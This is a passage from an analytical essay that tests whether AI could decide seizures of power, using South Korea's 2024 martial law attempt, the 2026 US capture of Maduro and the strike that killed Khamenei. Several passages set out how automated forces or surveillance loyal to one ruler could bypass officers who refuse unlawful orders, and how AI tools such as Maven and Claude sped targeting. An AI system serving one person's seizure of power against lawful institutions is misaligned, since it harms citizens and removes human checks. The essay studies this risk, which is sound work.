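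The insurrection conviction is still under appeal. The special counsel has again asked for the death penalty, arguing that a life sentence was too lenient (The Korea Times, *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law*, 2026). The ruling is due on 26 January 2027 (홍 and 이, *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)*, 2026). At the last hearing, Yoon spoke for 79 minutes. He said that he had declared martial law to alert the public to a crisis, had always expected the Assembly to lift it, and had never ordered anyone to block the building or arrest politicians. Both the Constitutional Court and the trial court rejected this account, which would mean that he never tried to seize power. It also fits badly with the orders his own generals described.

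### Slow execution

The plan failed for at least three reasons: Yoon's forces moved slowly, he left communications working, and many of his subordinates did not want to do what he asked. Imagining the attempt with one of these causes removed at a time gives a rough sense of how much each mattered.

The clearest delay was the 43 minutes the special forces spent waiting for permission to fly. The Capital Defence Command, which controls the airspace, refused several times because nobody would tell it what the flights were for. With immediate permission, the soldiers would have reached the main building at about 11:14 p.m., ten minutes after the police sealed the gates and while many lawmakers were still on their way. They could have occupied a nearly empty chamber. The soldiers' reluctance would also have mattered less, because guarding an empty room is much easier for a reluctant soldier than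 pulling a member of parliament out of it.

Speed alone might therefore have prevented the vote, at least in that building on that night. This is probably the best evidence from South Korea for the view that AI would matter most during a seizure. However, the delay came from secrecy and had little to do with how fast anyone could think or fly. The head of the Capital Defence Command was one of the two generals whom Yoon later ordered to clear the chamber, so a telephone call beforehand could have prevented the delay. An AI planner might have noticed the problem, but a careful staff officer might have noticed it too.

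### Communications left working

Yoon tried to silence some critics by telling his interior minister to have the power and water cut at four news organizations and a polling company. The minister called the head of the fire service, who passed the request to his deputy, who passed it to the fire chief in Seoul, but nobody cut anything. The ministry responsible for the internet said it had received no requests connected with martial law. Lawmakers could telephone one another all night, and Lee could broadcast from the top of a fence, much as Turkey's president had still been able to use private television.

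A complete blackout from 10:30 p.m. would have hurt the defenders less than one might expect. Yoon had just told the whole country what he was doing, and the constitution told lawmakers how to reverse it, so they hardly needed a message to know where to go. They had 190 votes, 172 of them from the opposition, and needed 151, so a blackout would have had to keep 40 of those lawmakers away to stop the vote. That is possible, because a blackout would have made the crowd smaller and let rumours spread unchecked. The floor leader of Yoon's party was already sending its members to party headquarters instead of the Assembly.

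A blackout would have both hurt and helped Yoon's side. He ran much of the operation by telephone and rang the police chief six times, so he might have cut himself off as well. But some of the soldiers at the Assembly had learned about martial law only from the news. Without that news, they might have believed for longer that their mission concerned North Korea. A blackout alone would probably have delayed the vote and made it closer, but not prevented it.

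### Reluctant subordinates

Now suppose the helicopters had been just as late and the telephones had worked, but everyone had done as Yoon asked. The intelligence service would have started looking for the party leaders before 11 p.m., and the police might have caught Lee and Woo at the fence. Soldiers were inside the building 26 minutes before the vote, and they had between 12 and 22 minutes left when Yoon ordered them to clear the chamber. That is not long, but the office furniture in their way would almost certainly not have stopped special forces who were willing to hurt people.

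Even if obedient forces had arrived too late to stop the vote, they could have emptied the chamber afterwards and kept enforcing martial law. A vote to lift martial law works only if it is obeyed, and I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* notes that a South Korean president ignored one in 1952. Faster helicopters or a blackout could at most have prevented the vote, whereas obedient forces would have allowed Yoon to disregard it. He might well have failed later to govern a country whose largest union federation was calling a general strike, but he would have stayed in control that night. The forces' reluctance therefore looks like the most important of the three causes.

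Speed would not have overcome this reluctance, because an officer who thinks an order is illegal does not change his mind when it reaches him sooner. Yoon's side had already used haste and secrecy on the soldiers, most of whom did not know their destination until they were on the way. That got them to the Assembly, but many became unwilling once they saw unarmed staff behind a barricade and understood their mission.

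Singh's account of coups as a coordination game explains part of this behaviour. A soldier who stops for noodles has joined neither side and can still claim to have obeyed if the president wins. The vote then gave everyone the same signal about who was winning, and the withdrawal began nine minutes later. Hong's refusal fits Singh's account less well because, if Hong's version is accurate, he turned the president down within half an hour of the declaration, before anyone could know what the army would do. The same is true of Kwak, who held his men back while the outcome was still open and gave legality as his reason.

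An AI system that planned and passed on orders a hundred times faster than Yoon's staff would have reached the same generals and met the same refusals. Machines built to obey the president would have carried out the orders themselves, even if they were no faster than soldiers. The attempt to find the politicians stalled because two officials would not help, and a surveillance system under the president's direct control would not have needed them. But machines built to check orders against the constitution might have stopped at the chamber door as Kwak's men did, so it matters a great deal whether an AI system is loyal to the law or to one person. Davidson and colleagues' concern about who controls automated forces therefore fits South Korea better than the argument from speed.

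### When the plotter already commands the army

A president who attempts a self-coup is already the head of state, so he does not need to remove one. Yoon's orders went down the normal chain of command, and at first an officer who disobeyed them looked like a mutineer. Yoon had to stop the people who could lawfully overrule him or rally others against him, so his list contained legislators, judges and party heads, including the leader of his own party.

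Lawmakers were harder to remove all at once than a president and a few generals, because any 151 of them could lift martial law. Arresting Lee, Woo and Han would have removed the best-known opponents of martial law and meant that someone else had to preside. But Han had no seat in the Assembly, and without Lee and Woo there would still have been 188 votes, 37 more than needed. Planning for wider resistance quickly makes the list of people to arrest unmanageable. A retired general involved in the preparations had a notebook with plans to arrest about 500.

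The constitution also saved the defenders time. They knew at once from Yoon's broadcast that an attack had begun, and they did not have to agree on who was in charge or what to do, because the law already gave the decision to the Assembly. France's treaty with Gabon had saved time in a similar way in 1964. The defenders spent most of the 155 minutes between the declaration and the vote getting enough people into one room.

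The defenders' dependence on one room was also their main weakness. In July 2025 the Assembly voted to bar security forces from entering its building without the Speaker's approval. The rule gives an officer in Kwak's position a clearer reason to refuse an order, but it would restrain automated forces only if someone built them to follow it.

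## Caracas, January 2026: a president captured and a government left in place

On 3 January 2026, US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and flew him out of the country before dawn. Unlike the army that South Korea's president already commanded when he tried to take more power, this force was foreign, and it left the same night. Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over within two days, with his courts, ministries and generals still in place, and she was still acting president in December.

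Maduro had ruled since 2013. The electoral council declared him the winner of the 2024 presidential election without publishing the vote tallies. Tallies collected by the opposition showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. US prosecutors had charged Maduro with drug trafficking, and Washington described the raid as an arrest with military support. UN officials and many legal experts said the raid violated the UN Charter.

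### The build-up

The CIA had a team in Venezuela from August 2025, according to The Boston Globe's *Inside ‘Operation Absolute Resolve,’ the US effort to capture Maduro*, first published by The New York Times. Stealth drones watched Maduro, and someone close to him reported his movements. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the intelligence agencies learned where Maduro lived and travelled, what he ate and what pets he kept. Soldiers rehearsed the capture in a replica of his house.

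Over the same months the Pentagon assembled a dozen ships and more than 15,000 personnel, the largest US force in the region since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It first used them to strike boats it accused of carrying drugs, and those strikes had killed at least 115 people by the time of the raid. In *Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela*, Homestead and Kavanagh (2026) estimate that operations in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific cost at least $4.7 billion between August 2025 and March 2026. That sum includes the boat strikes and the months after the raid, so the raid alone cost far less.

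Venezuela's government could see most of this, but it did not know which night the raid would come. A few hours after the raid, Donald Trump said the Venezuelans "knew we were coming" and were in a ready position, according to Rev's transcript, *Trump speaks after US strikes Venezuela and Captures Maduro*. Caine said the force was ready in early December and then waited through Christmas and New Year for the right conditions. Trump said bad weather caused the last four days of the delay, as Kinnard and Price (2026) report in *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*.

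### The raid

Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Eastern time on 2 January, which was 11:46 p.m. in Caracas. More than 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases and ships. Some attacked air defences so that helicopters could bring in the soldiers. Other reported targets included military bases, port facilities and communications towers, according to The Aviationist. Ground fire hit one helicopter, but it kept flying. The Standard reported that nearly 200 US troops entered the city.

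They reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m. Eastern time, two hours and 15 minutes after the order. By Trump's account, Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, ran for a room with steel walls, and he got to the door but could not close it. The soldiers had brought blowtorches in case he shut himself in, so the room would probably only have delayed his capture. By 3:29 a.m., four hours and 43 minutes after the order, the force was back over water with both of them.

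About 80 people died. Homestead and Kavanagh count roughly 75 known deaths, though the groups they list (32 Cubans, at least 23 Venezuelan security officers and at least two civilians) add up to only 57. Their Venezuelan figure is close to the first official count of 24, which OPB's *At least 24 Venezuelan security officers killed in US operation* (2026) reported three days after the raid. On 16 January the defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López, said 47 Venezuelan soldiers had been killed. Adding the Cubans and the two civilians gives 81. More than 112 people were injured, according to EurAsian Times (2026). The Pentagon said seven US soldiers were wounded and none died.

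Maduro's defenders had months of general warning but very little warning of the attack itself. They fought, and Padrino said that most of the president's personal guard died. But the attackers had an easier task than coup plotters, who have to hold out until officers and officials accept them. The US force only had to reach the sea before enough defenders could reach the compound, so Venezuelan units elsewhere in the country had about two and a half hours to affect the outcome.

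### What cut the power

Parts of Caracas went dark during the raid. Trump said the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have", and Caine said Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered "different effects" to clear a path for the aircraft. Neither explained further. People briefed on the operation told The New York Times that a cyberoperation had temporarily shut off the power. Maggie Miller called the hints a "stunning disclosure" from a government that usually keeps such operations secret (Miller, in *Venezuela strike marks a turning point for cyber warfare*).

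Louise Marie Hurel, who studies cyber conflict at the British defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious. In RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, she attributes the blackout to jamming and graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, and only "possibly" to hacking. She also says the grid was already failing. One dam supplies 70 to 80 percent of the country's electricity, and a blackout in 2019 cut power in at least 18 states. Maduro blamed the 2019 blackout on an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed decay, including a fire that destroyed the lines from the dam to Caracas. The grid's poor condition makes it hard to tell an attack from a breakdown, and an attacker may not need much skill to cause a blackout.

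The two accounts can both be true. Hurel suggests that hackers might have cut power in places the bombs did not affect, or that hacking was a backup in case other methods failed. The officials who spoke to The New York Times were anonymous, but their claims were specific, and her argument does not rule them out. The size of the blackout is also uncertain. Trump said almost all the lights in Caracas went out, while the newspaper reported that parts of the city lost power.

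More importantly, Hurel argues that a cyberattack would not explain the raid's success even if it caused the blackout. The helicopters needed the air defences disabled, and jamming or bombs could do that whether or not the city had electricity. She also argues that once a military attack is under way, bombing infrastructure is more certain to work than hacking it. A large cyberattack can also reveal how the hackers got in, so they might lose access that would be more useful later for watching the government that remained.

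This is persuasive about the air defences, but it doesn't settle whether the blackout also made it harder for Venezuelan commanders to reach one another. There is little public evidence about that effect, which would matter most for the claim that AI could decide a seizure of power by cutting communications. Bombs reportedly hit communications towers too, so even a complete breakdown in Venezuelan communications that night would be weak evidence of what hacking can do.

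### The vice president takes over

Rodríguez at first called Maduro the country's only president and demanded proof that he was alive. The supreme court ordered her to take over the same day, and the army said it would recognize her. On 5 January her brother Jorge, the president of the National Assembly, swore her in. That day the government ordered the police to arrest anyone who had supported the attack, and pro-government armed groups set up roadblocks and searched cars. Even without Maduro, orders were still reaching the people who carried them out.

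The constitution made agreement easier because it named the vice president as the substitute. The court also helped Rodríguez by ruling that Maduro's absence was temporary, which let her serve for 90 days, with a possible extension to 180. A permanent absence would have required an election within 30 days. In July, nine days after two earthquakes had killed more than 2,500 people, MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that the 180 days were running out and that it was unclear what would follow. Jurists said that she had to step down and that the country had to hold elections (Lombardi, in *Delcy Rodríguez como encargada del régimen acentúa la crisis institucional en Venezuela*), but she stayed in office.

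The succession may have gone smoothly partly because some of the people involved had prepared for it. According to The Guardian, US officials said Rodríguez had told them in December that Maduro needed to go and that she would work with whatever came afterwards. She and her brother had reportedly been in contact with Washington for some time. If these accounts are accurate, Caracas is weaker evidence that a government can recover from a surprise decapitation, because the person who took charge had already thought about governing without Maduro. A vice president without such contacts might have taken longer to decide what to do, or might have chosen to fight.

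### What Washington obtained

On the day of the raid, Trump said the United States would "run the country" until a proper transition. PBS's *Trump holds news conference after announcing U.S. has captured Venezuelan leader Maduro* described the plan as vague and noted no visible US presence in Caracas. The next day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said Washington would not govern Venezuela but would use its blockade of Venezuelan oil to press for changes. Trump had also warned other Venezuelan leaders that what happened to Maduro could happen to them, and said a second, much larger attack was ready.

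The pressure produced many concessions. By 8 March human rights groups had confirmed the release of 621 political prisoners, out of more than 800 held before the raid. At the end of January Rodríguez signed a law that lets private companies run oil projects, reversing a central policy of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. In May her government deported Alex Saab, one of Maduro's former ministers, to the United States, where he may testify against Maduro. Washington has collected more than $13 billion from sales of Venezuelan oil and uses the release of the money as leverage. In August Trump announced a deal that he said gave the United States majority control over 65 billion barrels of oil reserves. Some Venezuelan economists called it unconstitutional, but Rodríguez endorsed it.

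Venezuela has still not held a new presidential election. Rubio told the Senate in January that the goal was a Venezuela with legitimate democratic elections, but in July Trump said the country was not ready for one and praised Rodríguez's work. By September neither of them thought a vote was feasible in the near future, according to Aristegui Noticias' *¿Habrá elecciones en Venezuela?* (2026). In an October address, Rodríguez promised elections without giving a date and said she was "the right person" to lead the process (MercoPress (2026), *I am the right person*). When The New Yorker asked whether she would run, she answered "I don't know" (Mann (2026), *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*). By December she was calling Maduro's capture the start of a transformation, and the presidential vote still had no date (Lopez (2026), *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*).

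The opposition gained much less from the raid than Rodríguez did. That day, Trump said its leader, María Corina Machado, lacked the support and respect to govern. She returned to Venezuela only in October, after ten months abroad and seven failed attempts. Rodríguez has been replacing some of Maduro's officials with her own choices. In July she removed José David Cabello, who had run the tax and customs agency for 18 years (Sanchez, 2026, *Delcy Rodríguez hace nuevos cambios en su gabinete*).

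In late 2026, Rodríguez governs Venezuela through the administration she inherited. She is under heavy pressure from the US government, which controls much of her government's oil money and has a say in its appointments.

### Removing a ruler and taking his place

An attacker can remove a ruler by reaching one person and overcoming his guards, but taking his place requires getting soldiers, judges, tax collectors and oil workers to follow new orders and keep following them. Myanmar's generals took control of the capital within hours because they already had an army that obeyed them and a vice president of their own to sign the papers. In Caracas the Americans removed Maduro but did not take his place. The officials under him had a lawful successor to obey and carried on.

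Washington could fairly be said to have taken his place in many respects, since it got the oil, the prisoners and a cooperative president without running any ministries. But it got these things by bargaining with a government that could still refuse, though at some risk to itself, and partly in return for letting that government stay. Washington also had a fleet offshore, control over oil exports and a believable threat to attack again. Few plotters have such resources, and a group of officers who captured their own president and then went home would have gained nothing.

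The case also weakens the link between removing a leader and paralyzing the government. Venezuela had an acting president within two days, and she had a working army and police force. The country's leaders gave in because another fight with the United States would have gone badly whoever was in charge. If Maduro had escaped, he would have faced the same fleet and blockade, although he might have been less willing to make a deal.

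### Months of preparation, hours of execution

The preparation took four to five months, depending on when in August the count starts, and the execution took less than five hours. The preparation therefore lasted more than 600 times as long.

| Stage | Time taken | What mainly set the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Watching Maduro and rehearsing | August to early December | Gathering intelligence, building a replica house and training |
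| Assembling the main naval force | Late August to mid-November | Moving ships, aircraft and troops |
| Waiting with the force ready | About four weeks | Weather, the choice of day and the president's decision |
| From the order to the compound | 2 hours 15 minutes | Flying time and attacks on air defences |
| From the compound to open water | 2 hours 28 minutes | Fighting, the capture and the flight out |

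AI could shorten the preparation much more than the execution. Software can search drone footage and intercepted messages for one man's habits far faster than analysts can, and it can test many versions of a plan before soldiers rehearse any of them. US forces reportedly used AI models in the operation. But much of the preparation would have taken just as long with or without AI. A carrier needs time to cross an ocean, a human source needs time to get close to a president, and the force spent its last month waiting for the right night.

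There was less to gain during the raid, because its speed depended mostly on the helicopters and the soldiers were already fast enough to catch Maduro at the door of his safe room. Better coordination might have reduced the risk to the soldiers, but arriving ten minutes sooner would not have changed who governed Venezuela afterwards.

Shorter preparation could still matter a lot to defenders. Maduro had four months to watch ships arrive, move between houses and look for a deal, and he used some of that time to offer Washington access to Venezuelan oil. A leader whose enemies needed only two weeks would have less chance to negotiate or arrange a succession. His successor would also have less time, which is a good reason to settle the succession before a crisis begins.

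## Tehran, February 2026: a supreme leader killed and a successor named in eight days

Eight weeks after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Israeli aircraft killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a joint war with the United States. A supreme leader serves for life and outranks the elected president, and Khamenei had held the post since 1989 without an official deputy. The attackers also killed the heads of Iran's armed forces that morning, so they removed much more of the leadership than the operation in Caracas had. Iranian forces fired back the same day, and eight days later an assembly of clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him.

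### The morning of 28 February

The Iranians had plenty of general warning, as Maduro had. Trump had threatened them for weeks and gathered a fleet off their coast, and Israel had fought a twelve-day war against them the previous June. But talks over Iran's nuclear programme were still going on, and Oman, the mediator, described a meeting two days before the attack as fruitful. The News' *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, says the United States and Israel had planned the attack for months. They adjusted the plan when they learned that Khamenei would meet senior officials at his Tehran compound on a Saturday morning. The night before, Israeli generals kept their cars out of their usual parking spots at headquarters in case Iranian spotters were watching, according to NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in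 the Iran war* (2026).

At 9:30 a.m., Israeli jets that had been in the air for hours fired as many as 30 precision munitions at the compound. Other attacks hit at least two more places in the city. Israel had disrupted parts of about a dozen mobile phone towers nearby to keep warnings from reaching Khamenei's guards.

The effect of the phone disruption is hard to judge. Khamenei had a bunker that Israel's bombs could not have reached, but the lift reportedly took more than five minutes to get there. With only two minutes' warning, he could not have reached it even if the phones had worked. Ten minutes might have been enough. The disruption therefore mattered only if someone in Iran had noticed the attack early enough to warn him.

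Iranian officials insisted for the rest of the day that Khamenei was alive, and the foreign ministry's spokesman called him "safe and sound". That evening the Institute for the Study of War (2026), an American research group, considered it unclear who was ruling the country. Iran had already fired missiles at Israel and at US bases in Gulf countries, according to DW's (2026) live coverage of 28 February. This first retaliation came less than fifteen hours after the strike, before the state admitted that its leader was dead or anyone formally took over his duties. The authorities confirmed his death early on 1 March.

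### Who died

Lists of dead Iranian commanders often mix deaths from the June 2025 war with deaths from the 2026 war, partly because Israel killed two successive holders of some posts. Euronews' *All Iranian officials and commanders killed in the past nine months* (2026) dates each death, naming 23 people killed in June 2025 and 35 killed between 28 February and 20 March 2026. Al Arabiya's *Which senior Iranian officials are confirmed killed in US-Israeli strikes?* (2026) agrees with it on the most senior deaths of 2026.

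| Post | Killed in June 2025 | Killed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supreme leader | | Ali Khamenei, 28 February |
| Commander-in-chief of the Revolutionary Guards | Hossein Salami | Mohammad Pakpour, 28 February |
| Chief of staff of the armed forces | Mohammad Bagheri | Abdolrahim Mousavi, 28 February |
| Defence minister | | Aziz Nasirzadeh, 28 February |
| Senior security adviser to the supreme leader | | Ali Shamkhani, 28 February |
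| Secretary of the Supreme National Security Council | | Ali Larijani, 17 March |
| Head of the Basij militia | | Gholamreza Soleimani, 17 March |
| Intelligence minister | | Esmail Khatib, 18 March |

The Israeli army said it killed about 40 senior commanders "in less than one minute" on the first morning, but Euronews lists only Khamenei and six others under that date. Part of the gap may be due to sources dating the deaths differently. Israel's first list, printed in Iran International's *The Israeli army published a list of seven officials killed* (2026), includes Mohammad Shirazi, the head of Khamenei's military office, and Saleh Asadi, an intelligence chief, but Euronews dates both deaths to 2 March. AFP (2026) noted that Iran had not confirmed Shirazi's death.

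### Years of surveillance

Israel made Iran the main target of its foreign intelligence service in 2001. By 2026 it had spent years collecting footage from nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras, data from mobile phone networks and reports from human sources. An Israeli defence official confirmed to NPR that Israel had hacked the cameras.

Analysts used software to combine scattered observations of Khamenei's guards into a record of each man's routine, which intelligence officers call a pattern of life. The record helps them notice changes, such as preparations for an important meeting. They also used social network analysis, which treats people as points and their contacts as lines between them. Someone with a modest title may connect many powerful people, and the Israelis applied the method to billions of data points to find decision-makers they had overlooked. According to The News, tracking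 one person used to require laborious visual checks, but software had automated much of that work in recent years.

People still made the final identification. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is present and who is with him. Signals intelligence indicated that the meeting was going ahead as planned, and the CIA had more concrete information from a human source. The Israelis judged that Khamenei would be much harder to find once a war had started, because he and his officials would move to bunkers. Their years of preparation gave them one good chance to strike while he was above ground that morning.

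### An advantage that lasted four hours

In *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, Uren (2026) argues that the attackers' dominance in cyberspace was extremely valuable for the surprise attack, "but only for a few hours". One reason is that knowledge of people's routines loses value once bombs start falling, because people abandon those routines. The other is that the victim can shut down its internet. Iran's government did this nationwide about four hours into the attack, which cut off some of the attackers' access. Uren suggests that a very successful cyber campaign may provoke a shutdown that ends it sooner.

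He doubts that Iran's government acted only to stop hackers, because it routinely shuts down the internet when it fears unrest. It had good reason to fear unrest that day, because Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were urging Iranians to overthrow their rulers, and hackers had used a popular prayer app to tell soldiers to lay down their weapons. Iran's surviving officials cut communications to help them keep power, much as Myanmar's generals had done in 2021 to help them take it, since a blackout makes it harder for opponents to find one another.

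The four-hour limit applies better to disruption than to intelligence. Israel killed Larijani, Iran's top security official, 17 days into the war and the intelligence minister a day later. It could therefore still find people who were presumably trying to hide, though it may have relied more on human sources by then. Louise Marie Hurel, who had doubted that hacking decided the Caracas raid, expected cyber espionage to stay useful after the first strikes. In RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, she calls it critical to preparing such an operation but not decisive on its own.

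General Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, went further, saying cyber and space operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate, or respond effectively". Iran responded within hours, though the US military said the damage to its bases was minimal. If the aim was to delay any response until the fighting was over, the disruption failed. It may still have made Iran's first salvo smaller or less accurate, but bombing Iran's commanders and missile forces would have had the same effect, so we can't tell from the result how much the hacking contributed.

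### What AI did in Tehran and Caracas

The best-documented use of AI is in the American bombing of Iran. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the main tool, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and a separate algorithm suggests and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit each one. A person checks the results and orders the strike. Anthropic's large language model, Claude, lets users ask the system questions in ordinary language and can look for patterns in thousands of detections.

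Accounts of Claude's role differ. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a reprint from The Washington Post, says Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped find and prioritize targets in real time. The Wall Street Journal's list of Claude's tasks, quoted in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), includes intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says Claude does not directly recommend targets and mainly helps Maven's other parts work together. If journalists credited Claude with the whole system's output, that would explain most of the disagreement, since older software in Maven could already detect objects. It would not explain all of it, because the Journal lists target identification specifically as one of Claude's tasks.

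Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign, said in a video message quoted by DefenseScoop that AI could cut work that once took hours or days to seconds, and that people would always decide what to shoot. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. Yet Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the first days of the campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq. That increase is much smaller than the gain in staff work, probably because a bombing campaign also needs aircraft and munitions.

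Faster targeting also leaves less time for checking. An American missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in the town of Minab. The building had once belonged to the military base next door, and the Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that targeting had moved too fast for the people who were supposed to verify it. A slower campaign would still have started with the outdated record, but analysts would have had more chances to notice the error.

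None of these accounts is about the strike that killed Khamenei, which Israeli aircraft carried out. The Financial Times' sources for that strike mentioned "algorithms" but didn't name any AI model. Omer Benjakob, who covers cybersecurity for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, told NPR that Israel "used, or very likely used" data-processing techniques that a layman would call AI.

There is less detail about Venezuela. Two sources told Axios that US forces used Claude during the raid as well as in the preparations (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Axios could not confirm what Claude did, and Anthropic would not say whether the military had used it in any particular operation. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had access to Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, but Reuters could not verify this report at the time.

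| Operation | AI that reports name | Reported tasks | Reported speed | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raid on Caracas, 3 January | Claude | None specified | None | What Claude did, and whether other models took part |
| Strike on Khamenei, 28 February | None, only "algorithms" | Recording guards' routines, finding overlooked decision-makers | None | Which software Israel used, and how far it relied on AI |
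| US bombing of Iran, from 28 February | Maven, with Claude as one component | Finding and ranking targets, matching weapons to them | Hours or days of work done in seconds | How much of the work Claude did |

On this evidence, AI added the most speed to the wider bombing campaign. Software probably also helped a good deal in finding Khamenei, but over years of preparation. On the morning of the strike, the attackers were waiting for the 86-year-old to arrive at a meeting.

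### Why the state kept working

Under article 111 of Iran's constitution, when a supreme leader dies, his duties pass to a council of the president, the head of the judiciary and a cleric from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and candidates. The Assembly of Experts, 88 elected clerics, must then choose a new leader as soon as possible. President Masoud Pezeshkian and Chief Justice Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei had survived the strike, and Alireza Arafi took the third seat on 1 March, so Iran had an interim leadership about a day after the attack.

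The attackers had killed the top military commanders but missed the politicians who were next in line. If they had also killed Pezeshkian and Mohseni-Ejei, article 111 would still have provided for substitutes, but someone would have had to choose them, probably with less agreement and in greater danger.

Choosing a permanent leader was harder. The foreign minister expected it to take one or two days. After several failed attempts to meet in person, the Assembly voted online on 3 March, and bombs hit its office in Qom before the count was finished. Mojtaba Khamenei reportedly won, but Larijani objected that members had to vote in person and stopped the announcement. At a second session, members saw the late leader's written will, which reportedly asked that nobody from his family succeed him. Commanders of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force set up after the 1979 revolution to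 protect the political and religious system, pressed members to choose Mojtaba anyway. He won the final vote on 8 March, with 59 of the 88 votes according to The New York Times, and the Assembly announced the result early the next day.

So the killing did delay agreement, as killing a leader usually does. The delay had little effect on the war because the armed forces could fight without a permanent leader, or even an interim one with full powers. The council received authority over military appointments and decisions on war only on 5 March, when Iranian forces had been fighting for five days.

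Part of the explanation is that the military had replacements ready. Pakpour had taken over the Guards after Israel killed Salami in June 2025, and when Israel killed Pakpour too, Ahmad Vahidi replaced him. The head of the Guards' missile force and several of his senior officers also died in the June war, so by February the Guards had recent experience of continuing to operate after losing senior commanders.

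The Guards had also prepared for losing contact with Tehran. Since the late 2000s they have organized much of their ground force into provincial corps, each meant to be able to fight on its own if cut off, under a doctrine known as mosaic defence. This is a form of pre-delegation, but it doesn't fully explain the retaliation on 28 February, since the Guards' missiles belong to a separate aerospace force. Missile crews may have followed standing plans, or surviving commanders may have reached them within hours. Either way, the loss of the supreme leader, the chief of staff and the head of the Guards in one morning did not stop the launches.

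Dispersing command makes a state harder to paralyse, but it also creates risks for both Iran and its enemies. Units that can fight without orders may keep fighting when their government wants them to stop, which can make a war harder to end. A local commander may also choose a target that the leadership would have spared.

### Who rules Iran in late 2026

Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since the strike, which injured him and killed his wife. He communicates in writing or through deputies. On 1 July Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had been making the decisions, and that it was unclear how much power Mojtaba had.

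The Guards' influence has grown since then. In August Mohsen Rezaei, who led them during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s, became secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates security and foreign policy. President Pezeshkian chairs the council, and Reuters' *Factbox-Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026) describes the secretary as its second-in-command. Rezaei has since put conservatives in charge of energy, food security and infrastructure, which the president's civilian government used to run. On 30 November he appeared on CNN in his Guards uniform and said that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed until Washington accepted Iran's conditions.

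On 5 December CIA Director John Ratcliffe said of the Guards, "They are calling the shots", and suggested that they could remove Khamenei if they wanted. He did not give his evidence. Stephen N R (2026), in *‘They are calling the shots’*, points out that the same appointments could mean that Khamenei is building his own authority through men he trusts. An influential association of clerics had also just recognized him as a marja, one of the highest ranks in Shia Islam. In *Tehran Games*, Azizi (2026), an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, thinks Khamenei is consolidating power and that Rezaei speaks for him on war and peace.

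On both readings, men from the Guards now run more of the state. The readings differ on whether those men answer to Khamenei, and his absence makes that very hard to judge from outside. A leader who rules only through letters depends heavily on the people who deliver them and carry them out. But Rezaei holds his post because Khamenei chose him, which is some evidence that Khamenei's decisions count.

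### Decapitation without a claimant

A defender of the claim about AI can reply that Tehran was not a fair test. Coup plotters remove a ruler to take his place at once, whereas the Israelis and Americans killed Khamenei and hoped that somebody else would take power. On this view, the Islamic Republic survived because nobody with troops in Tehran was ready to announce a new government immediately after the strike.

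Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, declared the Islamic Republic over and called people into the streets, but he had no army there. Many Iranians celebrated, and security forces shot at some of them, only weeks after the government had killed thousands of protesters. In Singh's terms, officers had no rival to join, so each could assume that the others would go on obeying. A general with loyal units in the capital might have changed that assumption. He would have had about a day before the interim council formed, and for most of that time the state insisted that the supreme leader, who was already dead, was still in charge.

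Such a general would also have faced problems that a faster strike could not solve. He would have needed to prepare his units without anyone reporting him, then persuade other officers to accept a government that Israeli bombs had helped bring to power. In the Assembly of Experts, anger over the killing reportedly helped Mojtaba Khamenei, the candidate the Guards wanted. Plotters who killed the leader themselves might avoid some of that anger, but they would still have to win over or defeat the rest of the Guards.

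So Tehran is weak evidence about what decapitation can do for a well-prepared coup, but much stronger evidence against premise 3 of the argument for AI, that defenders who lose their leaders, communications and time cannot organize a response. Iran lost its supreme leader and top commanders within minutes, had its communications disrupted and had no time to prepare, yet its forces responded that day. One could still defend the premise by arguing that the losses were incomplete, since some politicians and some channels survived. But the attacker had years of preparation, two of the world's most capable intelligence services and complete surprise, and enough politicians and channels still survived for the state to work. This suggests that it is very hard to deprive defenders of all three.

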